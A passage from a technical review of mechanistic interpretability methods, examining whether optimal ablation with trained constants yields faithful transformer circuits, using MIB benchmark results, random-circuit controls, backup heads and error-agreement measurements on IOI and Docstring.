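The overshoot of the IOI circuit shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges around the circuit, it favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. KL divergence penalizes this excess confidence. Suitable constants could reduce it on every prompt, for example by increasing the norm of the residual stream so that the final rescaling shrinks what the circuit writes there. The loss gap would fall whether the constants were correcting an artifact, because ablation had made the norm unusually small, or hiding a real omission, because the circuit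 leaves out heads that suppress the right answer.

Trained constants can't make up for everything a circuit lacks, because random circuits still scored far worse than optimised ones with constants trained in the same way. But a random circuit lacks nearly everything, and the more important case is a circuit that lacks one essential part. A better test would be to remove the name movers from the hand-found IOI circuit, retrain the constants and measure how much of the damage they repair. If they repaired little, the 29% figure would be good evidence for the hand-found circuit. For now, the figure shows that this circuit can come close to the best one of its size with constants trained for it.

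### Optimal ablation on the MIB benchmark

In MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained constants on labels, one component at a time, and used them only to rank edges by attribution patching. They scored all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation, so the benchmark did not measure any circuit's performance with the trained constants in place.

MIB grades a search method on a series of circuits, with sizes from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. Its two summary scores use the normalised faithfulness f, which is 0 for the empty circuit and 1 for the full model:

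CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ | 1 − f(Cₖ) | dk

where Cₖ is the circuit with a fraction k of the edges. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that match the model, and 0 is best. Suppose f is 0.7 for half of the sizes and 1.3 for the other half. CPR is then 1.0, because the shortfall and the overshoot cancel, but CMD is 0.3. Mueller and colleagues also build the circuits differently for the two scores. They use the edges with the highest values for CPR, and those with the largest absolute values for CMD, which lets in edges that hurt performance.

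Both integrals give the same weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so circuits with up to 5% of the edges determine only about 5% of the score. The random baseline, for example, scores about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, which is what a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing at half the edges and everything at full size. Li and Janson's circuits of 385 to 1,000 edges contain 1–3% of GPT-2 small's edges, so circuits in that range have little effect on these scores.

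The table compares three kinds of replacement value for edge attribution patching. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer stated in the prompt. Each cell gives the result on the public test set, then the result on the private test set.

| Score, model and task | Optimal | Mean | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMD, GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.03 / 0.03 |
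| CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.16 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.24 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, MCQA | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.07 / 0.12 |
| CPR, GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.95 / 1.07 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 1.20 / 1.26 |
| CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.34 | 0.26 / 0.27 |
| CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, MCQA | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.85 / 0.84 |

Counterfactual values usually gave the best circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since searching with counterfactual values most closely resembles the test. They describe the scores for mean and optimal ablation as similar, though optimal ablation did clearly better on MCQA for CMD and on GPT-2 small for CPR. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, optimal ablation also beat counterfactual ablation on CPR by a wide margin, even though the scoring rule favors counterfactual values. Optimal ablation has no scores for the two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and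 Llama-3.1 8B, because training the constants was too slow.

One of MIB's tests scores search methods without using an ablation rule. Mueller and colleagues trained a small transformer to perform IOI through a known circuit, then measured how often a search method ranks an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it. Search methods scored 0.78 with mean values, 0.77 with optimal values and 0.73 with counterfactual values. The differences are small and come from a single tiny model, but counterfactual values no longer had an advantage in this test.

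MIB also tested UGS, with counterfactual values in place of trained constants. On IOI, its CMD was 0.03 in both GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5, close to the best methods. On MCQA, its CMD was 0.20, compared with 0.07 for plain edge attribution patching. So UGS clearly outperformed other methods in Li and Janson's experiments, but it doesn't do so on every task. It also needs too much memory to run on the larger models with an 80-gigabyte GPU.

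The benchmark's only finding about optimal ablation is that constants trained one component at a time are a middling choice for edge attribution patching when the final test uses counterfactual values.

### Later searches

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the next round of MIB results, a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. None of the methods trained the replacement constants, and the organisers again scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation. The improvements came from other parts of the search. One team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. Another, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores from three kinds of attribution patching and a learned mask. This raised the average CPR over three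 model–task pairs from 1.59 to 1.83, while the average CMD stayed at 0.03.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows that a higher CPR can be a poor guide to faithfulness. On twelve model–task pairs from MIB, MAttr had a higher CPR than the paper's own method, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. On CMD, which penalises overshoot and where lower is better, MAttr averaged about 0.92 and the paper's method about 0.24.

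Some mask methods deliberately avoid constants. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues that a search that replaces values with zeros or means can find a circuit that compensates for the ablation, or even learn a new solution to the task, instead of uncovering the mechanism the model normally uses. It therefore uses values from altered prompts as replacements. The same concern applies at least as strongly to constants that the search itself can adjust.

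*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does train its replacement values, though it is partly a pruning method. It poses the search as a single problem, which is to choose k units and a constant for each so that the network's loss on the correct labels is as low as possible. The later layer's bias can then absorb each constant, as in the older work on pruning channels. It also allows a more flexible replacement,

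replacement = β + B · (activations of the retained units)

where β and B are fitted values. This carries information about the current input whenever B is not zero, so it is not a total ablation. It tests whether the retained units can stand in for the removed one, which is a different question from how well the network does without that unit's information.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) present the closest successor to Li and Janson's search in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Huang and colleagues first rewrite a trained transformer as an equivalent program, which is far too long to read. They then prune it with UGS, training the constants alongside the mask and updating them only where an input is fully ablated. The objective combines KL divergence from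 the original model with a penalty on size. Finally, they replace the remaining learned operations with simple, named ones where they can.

They applied this to small GPT-2-style models trained on tasks such as copying a sequence, finding the most frequent symbol and matching brackets. They counted a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, its top prediction matched the model's at every position that mattered. The method often recovered short, readable programs from models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training, but it did not succeed on models that failed on longer inputs.

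This contrast is some evidence that trained constants cannot make just any small program imitate a model. If they could, the method should have produced short programs for both groups. But the procedure also replaces each rescaling step in the transformer with a fixed linear operation, which tends to do little harm in the models that handle longer inputs. The failures may therefore come from this replacement rather than from a limit on what trained constants can do.

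## Whether trained constants can create the behaviour

A constant trained by optimal ablation contains information about the task, though not about the current prompt. Li and Janson acknowledge the risk that, if the constants have too much freedom, training them could work like fine-tuning. A circuit could then reach a low loss gap by learning the task, even if it lacks the components that perform the task in the full model.

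A trained constant is the same on every prompt, so it cannot indicate whether the answer to an IOI prompt is "Mary" or "John". The circuit has to get that information from the prompt. But constants can make up for other things that the circuit lacks.

Trained constants can supply the task's usual answers. Mean activations over IOI prompts can already raise the logits of all names, and training can adjust the size of this increase until the predictions fit the full model's.

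Constants can also push a later component into a more useful range. Suppose a neuron receives two signals, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 0 or 1, and fires when

x₁ + x₂ + c > 0

where c is a constant. With c = −1.5, the neuron fires only when both signals are present. With c = −0.5, one is enough. Changing the constant turns an "and" into an "or", although c carries no information about x₁ or x₂.

A constant might switch on a dormant mechanism, a pathway that could produce the behaviour but does not contribute to it in the intact model. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, s − 5), and s is always 0 or 2, so its output is always 0. If a constant adds 4 to the neuron's input, the output becomes 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 2, so it now depends on s.

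### Optimal ablation as bias training

In each of these cases, the constant acts as a bias, a fixed number added to a component's input. The formula for the input to a node v shows that this is more than an analogy, because the sum separates into two parts:

input to v = Σ zᵤ (over edges in the circuit) + Σ aᵤ (over ablated edges)

The second part is the same on every prompt, so optimal ablation is equivalent to deleting edges and then training new biases with all the weights frozen. These biases are more constrained than ordinary ones because each component sends the same constant along all its ablated edges.

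Li and Janson reply that optimal ablation "strictly decreases the amount of computation available to the model". It only adds constants, and it allows no transformation that the later layers could not already perform. This is true, but training a network's biases adds no operations either. Whether constants can create the behaviour depends on how much the existing operations can do once their biases change. Li and Janson seem to have some doubt about their own reply, since their worry about using a separate constant for each edge would make no sense if constants never added capacity.

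Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied how much biases can do alone. They considered a network with one hidden layer,

y(x) = Σ Aᵢ · φ( Bᵢ·x + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over the hidden units and φ is a function such as ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. They drew the weights A and B at random, froze them and allowed only the biases bᵢ to change. They proved that if the layer is wide enough, some choice of biases will almost certainly approximate any given continuous function on a bounded region, to any accuracy. The result also holds when the network adds the layer's output to its input, as a transformer does with an MLP block.

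The proof starts with an ordinary small network that approximates the function. In a very wide random layer, some units will happen to resemble each unit of the small network. Setting the biases of all the other units low enough switches them off by keeping their outputs at zero, which leaves a near copy of the small network.

This argument needs extremely wide layers, and Williams and colleagues present it only as proof that suitable biases exist. In their experiments, far fewer units were enough. They trained only the biases of a layer of 32,000 units on seven image-classification tasks, using the same frozen random weights for every task. Accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks, and significantly worse on only one. The fully trained network had about 25 million trainable parameters, while the bias-only network had 32,000.

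These results don't carry over directly to GPT-2 small. Each of its MLP blocks has only 3,072 neurons, and the constants can't set each neuron's bias independently, because they only add one vector of 768 numbers to the block's input, and fixed weights determine how that vector affects each neuron. On the other hand, GPT-2's weights are already trained, while random weights are arguably the worst case for this kind of learning. Williams and colleagues also note that researchers already fine-tune language models by training only their biases. Their work doesn't show that trained constants create IOI behaviour, but it does show that Li and Janson can't rule this out just because constants add no operations, so an experiment is needed to settle the question.

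### The random-circuit control

Li and Janson tested whether trained constants could make almost any part of the model perform the task. If so, random circuits with trained constants should score nearly as well as optimised ones. To build a random circuit, they included each edge with a fixed probability and removed any edge that was not on a path from the input to the output. They kept the circuits with 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than, then compared them with UGS circuits in the same size ranges.

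In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the loss across random circuits. The z-score is the UGS circuit's loss minus the average random loss, divided by the spread. The last column is the random loss divided by the UGS loss.

| Task and ablation | Random loss | UGS loss | Spread | z-score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 0.200 | −21.3 | 17 |
| IOI, resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 0.085 | −55.7 | 4 |
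| IOI, counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 | 0.049 | −82.4 | 22 |
| IOI, optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 0.024 | −100.6 | 15 |
| Greater-Than, mean | 1.010 | 0.033 | 0.020 | −49.3 | 31 |
| Greater-Than, resample | 2.109 | 0.056 | 0.039 | −52.9 | 38 |
| Greater-Than, counterfactual | 1.785 | 0.021 | 0.027 | −64.8 | 85 |
| Greater-Than, optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 | 0.011 | −80.8 | 31 |

Under optimal ablation, random circuits perform far worse than the optimised ones, so the constants cannot do the task alone or with a small, arbitrary set of edges. Li and Janson conclude that optimal ablation probably highlights specialised components that already exist. They note that optimal ablation also gives the most extreme z-scores on both tasks, but doubt that differences between z-scores of this size mean much.

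That doubt is justified, because on IOI the difference between random and optimised circuits is smaller under optimal ablation (2.55) than under mean ablation (4.27). Optimal ablation gives a z-score of larger magnitude only because its spread is about an eighth as large. With the spread from mean ablation, the z-score would be about −13 instead of −101.

The small spread may itself be an effect of training the constants. Suppose the full model always gives the right name a probability of 0.6, there are 100 equally common names, and the rest of its prediction never changes. A circuit that carries no information about the prompt does best by spreading the 0.6 evenly over all 100 names, which gives a loss of

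0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.006) = 0.6 × log 100 ≈ 2.76

Any other uninformative circuit would reach the same loss, whatever its edges, if its constants could produce that prediction. The figures in this example are invented, but a loss floor like this would explain why real random circuits score so similarly. It would also mean that the constants were supplying the task's usual answers.

Optimal ablation has no clear advantage in the ratios either. Its ratio is slightly below that of mean ablation on IOI and about the same on Greater-Than, while counterfactual ablation has a higher ratio on both tasks. Compared with mean ablation, optimal ablation lowers the random loss by 40% and the UGS loss by 33% on IOI, and by 11% and 12% on Greater-Than. Trained constants therefore reduce the loss of irrelevant circuits and good ones by similar proportions. This could be because mean ablation does similar damage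 to both, or because the constants compensate for faults in both.

Training for only 200 batches probably understates the separation. In a smaller check, the random circuits improved little with further training, whereas the loss of an optimised circuit typically fell by more than half after the first batch. If full training gave the optimised IOI circuit the same 32% lead over counterfactual ablation as at 1,000 edges, its loss would be about 0.13 and the ratio about 21, which is higher than under mean ablation but no higher than under counterfactual ablation.

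More fundamentally, random circuits are too weak a baseline because they almost never contain most of a working mechanism. If edges were chosen independently, a random 450-edge circuit would have less than a 3 in a million chance of containing any three given edges.

Researchers often compare a circuit with random circuits to check that its score is better than chance. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), for example, estimates the probability that a circuit is more faithful than random ones of the same size. But many different circuits may pass such a test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated searches on the same copying task produced circuits with different edges that were functionally interchangeable. A good score is therefore not enough to determine which of several possible routes the intact model relies on.

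### Dormant mechanisms and backup heads

Li and Janson accept that optimal ablation may elicit mechanisms that the model did not previously use for a task, especially if several computational paths lead to the same answer. They think this is unlikely to be a serious problem when the task is complex enough, because a model with many dormant mechanisms for one task would waste capacity it could use for something else.

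The IOI task complicates this argument. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers in GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight documented backup heads compensated for much of the loss. Ablating the name movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so the backups contribute far more when the name movers are ablated than they do in the intact model.

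Gong and colleagues also proved that ordinary importance scores can miss such components entirely. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. To tell them apart, their method measures a head's ablation effect twice:

score = effect after removing the name movers − effect in the intact model

A backup has a high score because its effect grows when the main heads are removed. A head scores near zero if it has little effect in either case or is equally important in both. The score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

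Gong and colleagues checked that this was not just a general response to damage. Removing other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers for depth and effect on the output, gave only 40%. When they removed the name movers but froze the high-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads could not respond, performance fell sharply. The method also found useful additions to circuits in eight other models from six architecture families, so backups are probably not unique to GPT-2.

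This weakens the argument that dormant mechanisms are rare but doesn't fully refute it. The backup heads duplicate only the last step of the IOI circuit, and they still depend on earlier heads to identify the repeated name. A complete second mechanism for the task may well be rare, but a circuit search can give a misleading result without one. It could keep the backup heads, drop the name movers and train the constants to hold the backup heads active. The resulting circuit would match the full model's predictions while misrepresenting which heads normally copy the name.

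### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers had already debated dormant pathways in work on subspace patching, which replaces only part of an activation with its value from another prompt, as distributed alignment search does. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway the model never uses.

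Their simplest example is a network that outputs its own input x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so

output = 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

Only unit 3 normally affects the output, because unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and unit 2 is connected but always zero. Suppose the network runs on x = 1 and a researcher patches in the value from x = 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch produces this output without changing unit 3, by using the variation in the disconnected unit 1 to activate the dormant unit 2.

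Makelov and colleagues found what they took to be the same effect in GPT-2 small. On IOI, they trained a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit. They expect such directions to exist in most MLP layers that lie between two components that communicate, because those layers have many directions that don't affect the next weight matrix's output. They still accept some uses of subspace patching. In the residual stream, they found another direction for the same position information and confirmed its role with further experiments.

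Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the test for illusory directions, which removes the part of a direction that the next weights ignore and checks whether the patch still works. They applied it to unit 3, the unit that carries the signal in the small network. The patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, leaving only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject unit 3. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that calling this an illusion is a mistake.

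Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The trained directions in MLP layers produced the intended answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of these prompts right. They took this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and regarded any pathway that patching did reveal as part of the network's latent causal structure.

Their objection to the test is convincing, but the problem in the original example remains. No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), and unit 2 is zero on every input, so the patch's success is poor evidence about how the network normally copies x. Claims in circuit research are usually about what the model does without intervention, so whether to call unit 2 an illusion or latent structure matters less there.

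In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared the effect of a learned patch with that of patching the whole state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the rest would push the answer in the opposite direction. On a movie-review task, they trained a direction in the last state before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Patching along this direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, rather than to maximise the effect, removed most of the excess.

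This is somewhat reassuring for optimal ablation. KL divergence from the full model also has a target, so training on it doesn't reward overshooting. Constants trained on labels, like those in MIB, lack this safeguard. But matching the target doesn't show that the model computed its output in the usual way. In the three-unit network, the patch produced exactly 5, the correct output, through a unit that is normally inactive.

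### Stronger controls

Removing the name movers from the hand-found IOI circuit and retraining the constants would be a more demanding test, but the backups could compensate for much of the loss. It would be better to remove the backups as well, or the heads that detect the repeated name. The constants cannot replace the missing information, so if retraining them restored the behaviour, the information must be reaching the output by another route. The researcher could then ablate that route in the full model to see whether it normally contributes.

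Zhang and colleagues added heads to the hand-found IOI circuit to recover the model's wrong answers. The selected heads did better than random additions of the same size, which are a harder control than a circuit built entirely at random. Taking the replacement values only from prompts that the model gets wrong also recovered more of the wrong answers, but raising the logit of the repeated name did at least as well. In this case, a general push towards one kind of answer could account for the benefit of better-fitted replacement values. These experiments used means and resampled values, so they do not directly test optimal ablation.

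An untrained network would provide another control, but the usual loss would have to change because the network's own predictions are close to uniform and would be easy to match. The constants should instead be trained to match the trained model's predictions while the untrained weights stay frozen. If a small circuit with trained constants did well, its score could not be evidence of a mechanism that the model had learned. Conmy and colleagues found some overfitting by learned masks in their experiments on reset networks, but they did not train the replacement values.

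Researchers could also test whether trained constants can produce behaviour that the model doesn't have. On IOI, the target could be the full model's prediction with the two names swapped, which requires the same information from the prompt but the opposite answer. If circuits with trained constants matched the swapped predictions almost as well as the real ones, a low loss gap would be weak evidence that a circuit is faithful.

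The closest experiment so far is the nonsense pronoun task in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, where choosing which nodes to keep was enough to create the behaviour without any trained constants. Training constants as well could only make the behaviour easier to create.

The same post shows how a search can replace one mechanism with another. In the intact model, one attention head attends from the final token to the person's name. The pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task kept none of the parts that direct the head's attention, so the head attended equally to every earlier token. The circuit still worked because it kept only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

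Testing on new kinds of prompt can expose such substitutions. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people named in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 found circuits with low loss. Many of these gave almost no probability to the right word when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave it 81% on average. To run this check on circuits with trained constants, researchers would only need to train the constants on some kinds of prompt and score them on others.

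Li and Janson ran one test that goes beyond matching predictions, in a separate experiment on GPT-2-XL. They replaced the outputs of all the attention layers after a chosen layer with trained constants, at the final token position only. The loss fell below 0.01 by around layer 35 of 48. They then removed one direction at a time from the chosen layer's state and checked whether the predictions of the ablated and full models changed by similar amounts and in similar ways. At every layer, the model with constants tracked the full model better than the tuned lens, an older method that uses a trained linear map to predict the model's final state. So constants trained only to match predictions can also preserve much of how a model responds to interventions. However, this ablation left the MLP blocks and all the earlier layers intact, while a circuit test removes nearly everything. Repeating the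 test on circuits would mean changing a retained head's output in both the circuit and the full model and comparing the results.

A commenter on Drori's post suggested a further check in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate. The adversary picks the combination that raises the loss most, but must use the same one for a whole batch of prompts so that it can't exploit random noise in individual prompts. A circuit that explains the behaviour should still perform well under any such combination, since the discarded nodes are supposed to be irrelevant. With optimal ablation, the adversary would switch discarded components between their learned constants and their real outputs. A circuit that needed several constants together to activate a dormant pathway would probably fail when the adversary restored some of the real outputs.

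## Whether a high score means the circuit reproduces the model

When Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, it ranked the wrong name above the right one on 884 of them. A program that always chose the name appearing only once would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time. It would do the task slightly better than GPT-2 but would not reproduce the model, because it would make none of the model's mistakes.

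A circuit could get a high score in the same way. Optimal ablation is meant to prevent this by measuring distance from the model's predictions rather than from the right answers. But this distance is averaged over prompts, so rare mistakes barely affect it.

### Correct agreement and error agreement

Zhang and colleagues score the two kinds of prompt separately. They give the model and the circuit the same short list of candidate answers, and count whichever candidate has the highest logit as the choice. On IOI the candidates are the two names in the prompt. On Docstring they are the right argument name and 13 others. Then:

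- correct agreement is the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit makes the same choice
- error agreement is the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit makes the same wrong choice

If ε is the model's error rate,

overall agreement = (1 − ε) · correct agreement + ε · error agreement

On IOI, ε is 0.0088, so even raising error agreement from 0 to 100% would add less than one percentage point to the total. On both measures, random guessing scores 50% on IOI but only about 7% on Docstring, where a different wrong answer counts as a disagreement.

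A low KL divergence does not guarantee high error agreement, even on a single prompt. Suppose the model gives the wrong name a probability of 0.52 and the right name 0.48. A circuit that reverses these figures has a divergence of only 0.003, but it chooses the right name where the model chooses the wrong one. If the model instead gives the right name 0.95 and the circuit gives it 0.80, the divergence is about 30 times larger, but both choose the right name. Correcting the first kind of mismatch would therefore do little to lower the average divergence that training minimizes.

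### Results under three ablation rules

Zhang and colleagues tested the hand-found circuits for both tasks, along with circuits from three search methods: ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over edges. All three methods look for circuits that match the model's full predictions, including its mistakes.

For optimal ablation, they followed Li and Janson's recipe closely, training a new set of constants for each circuit to match the model's full predictions. Training took roughly 10,000 batches of 16 prompts on IOI and 5,000 on Docstring, and stopped once the divergence on separate validation prompts had not improved for three passes through the data. Mean ablation was more flexible because it used a separate average for each position and, on IOI, for each template.

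The table gives the normalised faithfulness f, correct agreement (%) and error agreement (%), in that order. Some figures may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, hand-found (26 heads) | 0.956 / 99.5 / 15.2 | 0.644 / 91.2 / 40.6 | 0.906 / 100.0 / 10.0 |
| IOI, ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 / 97.3 / 11.8 | 0.887 / 91.5 / 24.8 | 0.869 / 99.7 / 8.1 |
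| IOI, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 / 99.1 / 41.7 | 0.905 / 97.8 / 51.4 | 0.985 / 99.8 / 44.0 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning (256–268 edges) | 1.486 / 98.3 / 11.4 | 1.002 / 93.7 / 17.6 | 0.971 / 99.2 / 15.2 |
| Docstring, hand-found (8 heads) | 1.017 / 77.1 / 35.8 | 0.765 / 47.2 / 38.9 | 0.998 / 81.6 / 42.5 |
| Docstring, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 / 67.7 / 53.3 | 0.918 / 71.7 / 56.3 | 1.006 / 83.4 / 41.5 |
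| Docstring, ACDC (52 edges) | 0.990 / 74.8 / 37.2 | 0.866 / 59.0 / 42.0 | 0.898 / 78.9 / 39.1 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG (500 edges) | 0.651 / 65.6 / 69.4 | 0.842 / 66.3 / 66.3 | 1.043 / 89.9 / 60.0 |

With the trained constants of optimal ablation, the hand-found IOI circuit behaves much like a program that always chooses correctly. It matches nearly all of the model's right answers but only a tenth of its wrong ones. For all eight circuits, agreement on the model's right answers is highest under optimal ablation. Agreement on its wrong answers is higher than under mean ablation for four circuits and lower for the other four.

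The four circuits that improve on both measures are the hand-found Docstring circuit, the smaller Docstring circuit from ACDC, and the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits on IOI. The hand-found Docstring circuit has the largest gain in error agreement, at 6.7 points.

The Docstring circuit from EAP-IG shows the trade-off most clearly. Trained constants raise its f from 0.651 to 1.043, while its error agreement falls from 69.4% to 60.0%. Part of the change in f may come from the empty-circuit baseline, which also differs between the two rules, but the agreement figures don't depend on that baseline. Overall agreement still rises from about 67% to 79%, because the model gets 35% of these prompts wrong and the circuit agrees with it more often on the rest.

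Errors being rare cannot explain this case, because about a third of the prompts used to train the constants were ones the model gets wrong. The constants may be pushing the circuit towards right answers that the model doesn't reach, which would be unwanted help, or they may be replacing one wrong answer with another. Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how often the circuit gives any wrong answer on these prompts, which would distinguish these possibilities, but they don't report the result.

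### Reproducing errors or just making more of them

The hand-found IOI circuit has four times as much error agreement with the model under resampling as under optimal ablation. This difference may not count against trained constants, because resampling also makes the circuit fail on 9% of the prompts the model gets right. A circuit that picks the wrong name more often will match more of the model's wrong choices by accident.

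A model's errors tend to be narrow, so a small disturbance could reverse them. To make the comparison fairer, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correctly answered prompt that had nearly the same gap between the model's two highest candidate logits. The table shows how often each IOI circuit chose the wrong name when the model also did and when the model was right.

| IOI circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
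|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 14.8% / 5.1% | 40.0% / 28.7% | 10.2% / 1.6% |
| ACDC | 11.3% / 8.9% | 24.1% / 19.1% | 8.3% / 3.7% |
| EAP-IG | 42.4% / 18.1% | 51.8% / 26.6% | 45.8% / 7.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 11.1% / 7.0% | 17.3% / 15.7% | 15.4% / 7.3% |

Under resampling, the hand-found circuit seems to reproduce the model's errors mostly because it is unreliable. It chooses the wrong name on 40% of the prompts the model gets wrong, but also on 29% of equally close prompts the model gets right. Under optimal ablation, which uses trained constants, the circuit makes far fewer mistakes and is about six times as likely to make one on a prompt the model gets wrong as on an equally close prompt the model gets right. This ratio is higher under optimal ablation than under either of the other two rules for all four circuits.

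The absolute differences are less decisive. For the hand-found circuit, they are 9.7 points with means, 11.3 with resampled values and 8.6 with trained constants. These are too close to separate given the uncertainty. For the EAP-IG circuit, optimal ablation clearly leads, at 38.1 points against about 25 for the others.

These figures support Li and Janson's view that ordinary replacement values add interference. But even with most of that interference removed, three of the four circuits reproduce no more than about 15% of the model's errors.

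The same control removes some of the gap in larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-IG circuits on six combinations of model and task from MIB, using counterfactual values. For Llama-3.1 8B on hard school science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges had 80.0% correct agreement. On close calls this fell to 46.7%, lower than the circuit's error agreement of 54.9%. But for Gemma-2 2B on an easier set, correct agreement remained 15–21 points higher than error agreement for circuits with 5–20% of the edges, even on close calls.

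The Gemma results also show that a good benchmark score can reveal little about how well a circuit reproduces the model's errors. On the hard questions, Gemma's circuits had an average distance from the model (CMD) of 0.05, where 0 is perfect. But the circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Errors were not rare in that search, making up 38% of the prompts used.

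Giving the model's errors more weight in the search makes the circuit reproduce more of them but fewer of the model's correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with half of the total weight on errors, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

### What the omitted heads contribute

If the hand-found IOI circuit fails to reproduce the model's errors because it lacks the heads that cause them, adding those heads should restore the errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add at particular token positions, under mean ablation. Their search rewarded agreement with the model's errors and penalised both lost agreement on correct answers and the number of additions.

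The final circuit had 63 additions and was tested on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. On those 225, the additions raised the circuit's agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1%. On the prompts the model got right, agreement fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions with the same structure raised agreement on the errors to between 17% and 41%. Raising the logit of the repeated name, with the same loss of agreement on the correct prompts, brought it to only 20.4%.

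Zhang and colleagues traced the 137 newly reproduced errors to two main influences. Some of the added heads carry information about other words in the sentence, such as the object in "gave a bone to". This changes the signal that steers the name movers away from the repeated name, so they copy the wrong name. When the researchers copied only the altered steering signal into the original circuit, the circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When they replaced the object information with information from the word "snack", the right answer returned in 107 cases.

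The second influence starts in the first layer, where five omitted heads change how the correct name is represented. The name movers that promote a name then retrieve the correct name less, and the heads that suppress a name retrieve it more. Copying only this change into the original circuit reproduced 35 errors.

A trained constant could not supply either influence, because both depend on the particular words in the prompt. In Li and Janson's terms, the circuit misses these errors through deletion, which better replacement values would not fix. The low error agreement under optimal ablation therefore probably reflects a real fault in the circuit. Under resampling, the same fault is harder to see because the circuit makes so many other mistakes.

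The additions also improved both measures under resampling. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%, so the benefit does not depend on mean ablation. Zhang and colleagues did not try the enlarged circuit with trained constants. The enlarged circuit is no longer a compact explanation, because it adds 63 heads at particular positions to the original 26. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, about twice as much as before.

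### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

An imperfect score can still rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores correctly rank two circuits of the same size. They used four tasks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym (in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym). They also used ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers built to carry out known computations.

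They first left search methods out of it. Starting from each published or known circuit, they swapped some of its components for others, from a single one up to 75%, which gave up to 180 variants of the same size per task. They then measured two things for every variant:

- faithfulness, the KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation
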